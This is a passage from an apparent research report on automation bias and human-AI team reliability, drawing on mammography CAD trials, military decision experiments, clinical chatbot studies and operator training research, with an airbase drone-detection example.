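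Operators who have learned that the aid flags most drones may also search less carefully where it has flagged nothing, which is a form of automation bias.

The right remedy depends on the cause. In this example, difficulty alone accounts for 57.5 of the 60 percentage points. Persuading operators to search as carefully as they would without the aid would therefore cut the team's miss rate only from 8.7% to 8.45%. Reducing the 60% to 45% would require operators to get better at finding small, low drones, or the base to get a better camera. A test team can separate the causes by showing operators the same drones with and without the aid.

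### The mammography studies

Strigini and colleagues came to the problem from software reliability. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), independent teams of programmers had turned out to make correlated mistakes, and in one model this happened because some inputs are hard for everyone. Strigini and colleagues applied the same reasoning to computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). A trained reader then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. A miss is a patient with cancer whom the reader does not recall.

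They illustrated the model with hypothetical but realistic values. In the clinic, 90% of cancers were easy and 10% difficult, and readers using CAD missed 18.9% of all cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to miss an easy cancer lowered this only to 18.7%, because readers detected easy cancers nearly as well when the software missed them as when it didn't. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowered it to 17.1%, although there were only a ninth as many of them.

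Real data came from a British trial in which 50 readers examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with CAD and once without. The trial found that CAD had no significant effect on how many cancers the readers caught. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) separated the cancers that the software had marked correctly from those it had missed.

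| Share of cancers that readers missed | Software marked the cancer | Software missed the cancer | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading without CAD | 14.0% | 57.1% | 24.7% |
| Reading with CAD | 12.4% | 59.4% | 24.2% |

The software missed 15 of the 60 cancers, or 25%. Without CAD, readers missed 24.7% of all the cancers but 57.1% of those 15, so the same cancers were clearly difficult for both. Multiplying the two overall miss rates, which gives about 6%, would therefore underestimate how often the team misses a cancer. Alberdi and colleagues allowed for this and calculated that the team would miss 14.3% at best, if readers recalled every cancer that the software marked and did no worse on the others than without CAD. The team actually missed 24.2%.

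Nearly all of the gap between 14.3% and 24.2% came from cancers that the software had marked but readers did not recall. This mistake was easy to make, since in one study the software placed an average of about two marks on each case, many of them false. A 3% dismissal rate like the airbase's may therefore be too low an estimate for any aid that raises many false alarms.

The trial gave only weak evidence that a lack of prompts from the software made readers perform worse, since the rise from 57.1% to 59.4% was not significant. For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the set with CAD and 19 others without it. When the software had left a cancer's mammogram entirely unmarked, readers with CAD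 made the right decision 21% of the time, against 46% for those without it. After the researchers removed six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram, the figures were 33% and 54%.

This is fairly good evidence that a machine that gives no warning can make experts worse, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers could not assign readers to groups at random. The group with CAD also did worse on cancers that the software had marked correctly, 81% against 90%. That difference was not significant, but it may mean the groups differed in skill. The readers with CAD had also used it in the earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, so they had reason to expect it to perform better.

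It is also unclear whether the readers searched less. They may have noticed a suspicious area and then taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. Observers saw readers use missing marks in this way, and Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2005 that they had found no evidence of reduced attention. Telling operators to search harder would do little to help one who has already seen the drone and decided it is a bird because the aid did not mark it. It would also be a mistake to tell operators to ignore missing marks altogether. In the original trial, when the software left a healthy patient's mammogram unmarked, readers wrongly recalled the patient 9.7% of the time with CAD and 15.5% of the time without it.

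Averages can also hide differences between operators. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* and found that CAD helped the 44 less discriminating readers catch 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers. The six most discriminating readers caught 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult ones with CAD. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data, and the second group had only six readers, so that result needs repeating. If it holds, an airbase could not assume that its best operators are the least affected by the aid's mistakes.

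### Evidence from newer AI

Mammography software has improved a great deal since then, but it can still miss the same cancers that people miss. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed mammograms that a first reader, either a commercial AI or another radiologist, had annotated. Sossavi and colleagues analysed the results by regression but also published the counts that the team formula needs. The second reader missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first had missed (62%) and 13 of the 316 that the first had found (4%). Together they missed 12.2% of the cancers, compared with 14.1% for the first readers alone.

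Those counts combine AI and human first readers, so the 62% does not describe the AI alone. Because no second reader worked unaided, the study cannot separate the effect of case difficulty from the influence of the first reading. Second readers corrected the AI's mistakes more readily than a colleague's, mainly by removing its false alarms.

Two other studies suggest less overlap, though neither is strong evidence. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025), the cancers that an AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. But the researchers selected 26 cancers on which the AI and at least one person disagreed, which leaves out the cancers that everybody missed. In a small pilot, *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications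 on Screening Mammograms*, the AI did badly on two of ten cancers and most radiologists failed on four, and one cancer was in both groups. Chance alone would give an average overlap of 0.8 cancers, so one shared failure is almost no evidence either way.

Outside medicine, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so on such questions the AI's error can easily become the team's error.

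Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model what happens when a person and an AI rely on the same clues. The person may treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation and count the shared evidence twice. A more capable AI can then make the team less accurate. Their data came from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both now old models. The overlap was small, so the data could show little about double counting. They showed under-reliance more clearly, as people gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the team.

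Researchers still often assume that operator and machine errors are independent. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes independence as an idealised condition but lists it among the field's standard assumptions. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) defends it for easy cases, where human mistakes are mostly rare slips. The assumption is reasonable for those cases, but most of the shared failures in the airbase example come from the hard ones.

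If a second AI replaces the operator, the two AIs can still fail together. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared pairs of language models judging the same claims. With one method that reads a model's internal activity, errors had a correlation of 0.36, which fell to 0.26 when the two models came from different families. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that a human reviewer's errors should overlap less with an AI's than another AI's would, because people learn differently. This is plausible, but a smaller overlap may still not be zero, so the calculation should use a measured value.

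### How many trials a low miss rate needs

Suppose that crews face n hostile drones in trials and stop them all. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

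p ≈ 3/n.

With 95% confidence, 300 trials without a miss put the rate below about 1%, and 1,000 put it below about 0.3%.

Trials by the same operator are not independent, because someone who misses one low-flying drone is more likely than a colleague to miss the next. The intra-class correlation, r, is the correlation between two results from the same operator. If each operator does m trials, the variance of the average result is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as it would be with independent trials. Dividing the total number of trials by this factor gives the number of independent trials that would estimate the average equally precisely.

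If 20 operators do 50 trials each and the intra-class correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 1,000 trials give about as much information as 290 independent ones. If there were no misses, the miss rate could then be put below about 1%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would support. More trials with the same people would help less and less, since 20 operators can never give more information than 20/0.05 = 400 independent trials. Spreading the 1,000 trials over 100 operators would make them equivalent to about 690.

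This is only an approximation, because the factor was derived for the variance of an average and not for a run without failures. Also, if nobody misses anything, the results contain no differences between operators from which to estimate r, so the test team has to take r from earlier trials or assume a value.

Reusing the same cases also makes the evidence weaker than it looks. Alberdi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 55.8% to 63.0% for the 59.4% in the mammography trial, which is about as wide as it would be if the 749 decisions were independent. But those decisions concerned only 15 cancers, and a different 15 might have given a quite different figure.

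Testers can learn how well operators cope with the aid's misses only from the drones it misses, and 1,000 hostile drones would supply about 100 of those. The team formula lets testers show operators fewer drones. They can measure the aid's miss rate on recordings, without operators, and then show operators a set with many drones that the aid is known to miss. Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 study did much the same with cancers. Operators may notice that the aid has become unreliable and change their behaviour. To make this less likely, the researchers kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to that in the earlier trial.

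### What a software update does to the estimate

Suppose that version 4 of the drone aid misses 8% of hostile drones instead of 10%. If operators still missed 60% of these and dismissed 3% of correct flags, the team's miss rate would fall from 8.7% to about 7.6%. But if the update corrected only misses on easy drones, the remaining misses would all be on hard drones. Operators miss 70% of those, so the team's rate would fall only to about 8.4%. If operators also came to rely on the better aid and missed more than 74% of what it missed, the team's rate would rise above 8.7%.

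Technical tests can measure the fall from 10% to 8% within days, but they cannot show whether the operators' 60% has changed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid changes in configuration make it harder to generalise from particular tests. A thousand failure-free trials of version 3 therefore do not justify the same 3/n bound for version 4. Strigini and colleagues thought their model could predict the effect of small changes to the machine, but that larger changes might alter how people behave. Even in the early 2000s, at least two new versions of the image-processing software appeared after the mammography trial had begun.

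### The case against such numbers

Human error rates depend heavily on context. A third of the cases in the mammography trial were cancers, compared with fewer than 1% in screening, and readers worked alone, without their usual access to earlier mammograms and discussions with colleagues. The briefing can also matter. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild statement about the drawbacks of CAD had no effect on over-reliance, but a stronger warning reduced it. A figure such as 60% may therefore be less accurate for routine work than for the trial.

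Rare failures are a different problem because, as with airliners, no feasible amount of testing may reveal them. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that statistical sampling will not work for complex autonomous systems, because nobody knows how often each situation will arise. They also point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps at the same time. If every base runs version 3, one type of drone might get past all of them.

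These are good reasons to distrust a precise estimate, especially a low one. Strigini and colleagues answer critics who would rely only on large, realistic trials. They argue that such trials may be infeasible too, and that a model at least lets analysts use what they know about how people change. A model can also be useful when the human error rate is unknown. Suppose nobody knows how often operators catch what the drone aid misses. If they wrongly dismiss 3% of its correct flags, the team's miss rate must lie between 2.7%, if they catch everything the aid misses, and 12.7%, if they catch none of it. An authority that could accept 12.7% would not need a better estimate of how often operators catch the aid's misses.

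A sensitivity analysis can also show how much depends on the assumption of independence. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, write the probability of a joint error in terms of the correlation between the two sets of errors. With miss rates of 10% and 20%, their formula reduces to

P(both miss) = 0.02 + 0.12 × correlation.

A correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 2% to 5.6%, so a developer who reports 2% needs evidence that the correlation is close to zero.

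That claim is fairly easy to test, because it implies that operators miss only 20% of the drones the aid misses. If this were true, the chance of operators missing 20 or more such drones in 50 independent trials would be less than one in a thousand. Fifty trials could therefore be enough to refute the developer's 2%, whereas showing that a team misses fewer than one drone in a million would take about three million trials without a miss.

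## Laboratory experiments on how people rely on AI

The team formula requires a number for how operators respond when the machine is wrong. A good machine makes mistakes too rarely for researchers to wait for them, so in laboratory experiments researchers usually insert mistakes deliberately.

### The standard design and its measures

Participants make a series of decisions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, for which the experimenter knows the right answer. They get advice from an AI, or from something they believe is an AI, and some of the advice is deliberately wrong. In one version, participants answer first, then see the advice and may change their answers. In another, researchers compare decisions made with and without advice. Asking for an answer first shows which decisions the advice changed, but it may also make people think harder than they would at work, where the advice is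 often on the screen from the start.

Some researchers also reveal the right answer after each decision. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes a task in which participants used an aid's verdict to help judge whether items from a production line were faulty, and then learned the truth. They could therefore gauge both the aid's accuracy and their own.

Researchers measure over-reliance as the share of wrong AI advice that participants follow, and under-reliance as the share of correct advice that they reject. Both rates are necessary, because someone who accepts all advice scores zero on under-reliance. If a question has several possible answers, researchers must also check that a participant's wrong answer matches the AI's, as *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* did with trainee doctors.

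Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on wrong advice, and an omission error when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Most of the experiments below supply advice on every decision, so they can detect only commission errors.

Researchers also compare the team's accuracy with that of each member alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses the word "complementarity" for a team that does better than both. Whether a team beats its AI depends on how often the operator corrects a mistake and how often the operator spoils a right answer:

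team accuracy = AI accuracy + P(AI wrong) × P(operator corrects it, given AI wrong) − P(AI right) × P(operator spoils it, given AI right).

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its operator corrects 60% of its mistakes but changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. Together, the operator and AI are then right 80 + 12 − 8 = 84% of the time.

### Three experiments with scripted advice

In three experiments from 2023 and 2024, researchers scripted the advice instead of using a working AI. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The supposed AI suggested the right rating for each of the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and a wrong one for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80%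 of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

These differences are very large, but they are between good advice and bad advice. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted that the researchers did not compare either with unaided reading, so the experiment cannot show how much worse the radiologists did with bad advice than they would have done with no AI.

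*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for those with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI tend to overestimate it.

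I would be wrong to read these percentages as rates of over-reliance, because they mix right advice with wrong.

The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, little better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The top of the curve is uncertain because only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as containing enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, the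 135 participants in the first experiment changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In these cases, the 423 online participants in the second experiment changed their answer 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

Accuracy can fall below 50% because when a random adviser disagrees with someone who is usually right, the adviser is usually wrong. Participants could have noticed that the robot was useless, since a good adviser would have agreed with them more than half the time. But they had only 12 rounds and never learned the right answers. They were also unsure of themselves, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident to begin with. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military targeting, so it shows how readily uncertain people defer but is much weaker evidence of how often a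 trained crew would.

### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On a questionnaire about AI, the two groups had almost the same average trust score, 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1. Their behaviour differed much more. The public switched to follow wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all the easier rounds analysed, not just those with wrong advice, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores and other differences estimated the rates at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

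Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably too high. They say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, yet they analysed 1,592 rounds. With five easy rounds for each of 702 people, four-ninths of them with AI advice, there would be only 1,560 advised rounds in total. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

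People may also be poor judges of how AI has affected their decisions. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Both the 65 who improved and the 26 who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. A high rating therefore indicated that the AI had changed a student's answers, but not whether it had improved them.

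Questionnaires can still help to explain behaviour. Holbrook's participants changed their answers more often if they thought the robot was intelligent, which suggests that they believed the robot and were not just being polite. But to judge whether people use a system correctly, an authority needs to see how they respond to right and wrong advice.

### Experiments with working AI

Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested readers with real mistakes made by a commercial AI. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with the AI, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. For cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. For healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that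 readers correctly cleared rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI.

Eye tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze on the missed cancers slightly less often with the AI (0.44 times a second) than without it (0.47). This difference seems too small to explain a 32-point fall, so these readers, like some in the older mammography trial, may mostly have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. Every reader used the AI in the later round, so other changes between the rounds could also have contributed to the fall.

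Experience protects people from AI errors better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans, some with false AI findings. On those scans, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63.3% of the time both with and without the AI. This is weak evidence that experts are immune, because each group had only a few readers and the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were still affected.

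Wrong advice from a chatbot can mislead doctors even when they are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Those who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI, so it could not show whether wrong advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

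### When the team does worse than the AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

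The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. This hypothesis fits one set of experiments they describe, in which AI with the same accuracy and interface helped people to identify birds, but the team did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews. Results also depended on the type of task. Working with AI led to losses when people chose between fixed options and possibly to a gain when they created something, such as a text or image.

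These experiments mostly used older AI, but a newer review of generative AI found the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better member (*g* = −0.35). The exact figure is less certain than the general pattern, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated review. Still, the review doesn't support the idea that the loss might have been disappearing, which would have fit the studies from 2022 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, points out that those studies showed no overall effect in either direction.

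In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that access to the model did not save a significant amount of time either.

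Changing how clinicians and AI work together can narrow the gap between their joint performance and that of the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the clinicians' score with AI in either order.

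*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports how AI help affected 35,613 judgements by 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by AI. In one condition, people saw the AI's three best answers with a short reason for each. On questions the AI got wrong, the accuracy of three-person votes fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On questions the AI got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the total alone would not have shown the drop on questions where people could have corrected the AI. The researchers had not designed the comparison to establish cause, so they did not treat the difference as proof that the help was responsible.

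| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (in Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds (in Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis with a joint summary (*From Tool to Teammate*) | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |
| Safety-related judgements with three suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |

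People working with an AI sometimes do better than the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o alone answered 71% of questions correctly, which was better than the average person, and people working with it did better still. Kong and colleagues also used GPT-4o in their experiment, but found that the model alone did better than people working with it. A person can therefore still contribute when the AI is stronger, but a developer cannot assume that adding a person will improve the result.

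### What correct use means when the AI is better

The operator who corrected 60% of mistakes and spoiled 10% of right answers raised the accuracy of an AI that was right 80% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, an operator with the same rates would reduce accuracy to 95 + 3 − 9.5 = 88.5%, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. To avoid lowering accuracy, the operator could spoil no more than about 3% of the AI's right answers.

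Correct use of such a system may mean seldom overriding it, which is a problem for an assurance case that presents the operator as a check on every decision. If the airbase's drone aid were better than its crews at telling drones from birds, a crew that often rejected its flags would probably be using it incorrectly, even if the crew seemed conscientious.

Keeping an operator would then need other reasons. One is that some mistakes do more harm than others. In the example, the operator corrects mistakes on 3% of occasions and overrides right answers on 9.5%, so the operator is still worth having if each correction prevents more than about 3.2 times the harm that each wrong override causes. This could be true if the corrections mostly stopped the crew from jamming friendly aircraft. Another reason is that the operator has information the aid lacks, such as a late change to the list of friendly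 flights. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that full automation may be impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

Each of these reasons for having an operator needs its own evidence. If the operator is there to handle late changes to the flight list, the tests should include such changes and show that operators act on them. A legal requirement for a human decision is not evidence that the person will decide well.

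An AI that is better on average can still be worse on particular cases. Shi and colleagues found that unaided people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with the AI's 65.3%. But it is difficult to know which to believe. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods for choosing between the two answers, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that combining the answers improved accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI.

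Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be more promising than asking the person to check all of it. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance. At the airbase, the aid might classify flagged tracks while the operator searched for drones the aid had missed and kept track of friendly flights.

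### Explanations and confidence displays

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found that neither explaining an AI's advice nor showing its confidence made a significant difference on average, although designers often hope these features will make an AI easier to use correctly. In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, but that is weak evidence of better judgement. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will improve their scores, even an explanation that gives no indication of when the AI is wrong.

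Feedback may make explanations more useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review. Teams tended to beat their better member when participants received explanations and also learned whether decisions had been right, but tended to do worse when participants received explanations without feedback. People may need feedback to learn which explanations go with good advice. However, few of the original researchers had deliberately varied feedback, and the paper calls for experiments that do.

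Explanations often fail to help people notice bad advice from AI. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. Shi and colleagues showed people three answers, hoping to help them notice when the AI's top answer was wrong. When one of the other two was right, people who picked from the list chose it only 11% of the time in a test of lie detection and 16% in a test about values.

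An explanation is more likely to help if the user can check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. An operator can check a drone-detection aid more easily if it shows the camera picture beside the radar track than if it only states that the track "moves like a drone", which mostly gives the operator a reason to agree.

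Showing an AI's confidence can improve reliance only if that confidence tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America. But in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. Shi and colleagues found somewhat more useful signals. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the AI model Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right answer about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless signal.

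The best evidence that a confidence display helps comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on assessments by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

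The trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. Other models may also catch errors that researchers insert more easily than mistakes that a model makes on its own. Language models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the light could be green when a physician needs a warning.

General assurances about testing are less useful than information about the case at hand. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested adviser would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment advice with either label was equally likely to be wrong. The label could therefore make cadets accept more advice, but could not help them tell which advice was right.

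### How far the figures apply to real operators

The AI advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than most authorities would accept. It was wrong in 12 of 40 cases for Dratsch's radiologists, 28 of 60 for Chen's readers and three of six in the ChatGPT trials. The overall losses are therefore too large to apply directly to a more accurate system. In the 2025 trial, errors in half the cases lowered the adjusted average score by 14 points. If physicians reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong in 5% of cases, the loss would be about 1.4 points.

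Operators whose AI rarely errs might not react like participants in an experiment where it errs often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. An experiment with frequent AI errors may therefore exaggerate the total harm but underestimate how often an operator would follow a rare mistake.

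The stakes were also low. West Point cadets received a small course bonus for completing a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and no one was harmed if Holbrook's participants fired at civilians. Real danger might make operators more careful, or stress might make them defer more, but these experiments cannot show which. The medical tasks were often simplified too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of diagnostic chatbots used written cases or structured tasks, whereas a doctor with a patient must decide what to ask while still forming a view.

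Many participants were also not the system's intended users. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited through online work platforms benefited less from AI than others did. Even the cadets had not yet served as officers. Dratsch's 19.8% and the cadets' 8.3% are therefore poor estimates for an airbase crew, but the experimental designs are easy to reuse with that crew and its own aid.

Such a test would take a long time with a realistic error rate, but adding errors might make operators more alert. A test team could use a set with many errors to find out which ones operators miss, and a longer run with few errors to see whether they miss more when they have stopped expecting them.

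## Experiments on operator training

Training records support a claim of correct use only if the course changes what operators do when the system is wrong. Courses in general AI literacy cover how such systems work and why they make mistakes. More specific lessons cover one system's limits, for example that an airbase crew's drone-detection aid often misses small drones flying low over cluttered ground. In practice with failures, trainees work with the aid while it makes such mistakes, and instructors tell them afterwards what they got wrong.

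### Early experiments with automated aids

Psychologists tested several of these ideas on simpler automation decades before language models. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) reports that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (failing to notice what the aid missed). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details.

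In that experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on a simple flight simulator. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. An automated aid announced most of these events and recommended a response, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. All the students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Trainers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they had to. They told the third group that they had to check as well, and also explained that people over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them.

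*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment on training operators with an aid that sometimes fails. In the experiment, 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life support with an aid that announced and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail, but for about half of them it also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

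*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used a similar simulator with 88 students, all of whom had passed a test of diagnosing faults without the aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. It was then right either 5 or 20 times in a row before it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end.

| What people received | Commission errors | Omission errors |
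|---|---|---|
| An order to check every instruction (Skitka) | No significant change | No significant change |
| An explanation of automation bias as well (Skitka) | Fell from 64% to 43% of wrong instructions | No significant change |
| Practice with missed faults (Bahner and colleagues) | No difference | 18% of people at the first missed fault, against 80% with a warning only |
| An early wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | 4.5% of people, against 20.4% without it | Not tested |

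Practice with faults that the aid missed made people look at the instruments more often while the aid was silent, but did not make them check its diagnoses more carefully. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that tested the reverse. Trainees who had met wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard a warning, but they did no extra checking when it was silent. At the airbase, drills with false flags might therefore not improve the operator's search for drones that the aid has missed, so crews would need to practise with both false flags and missed drones.

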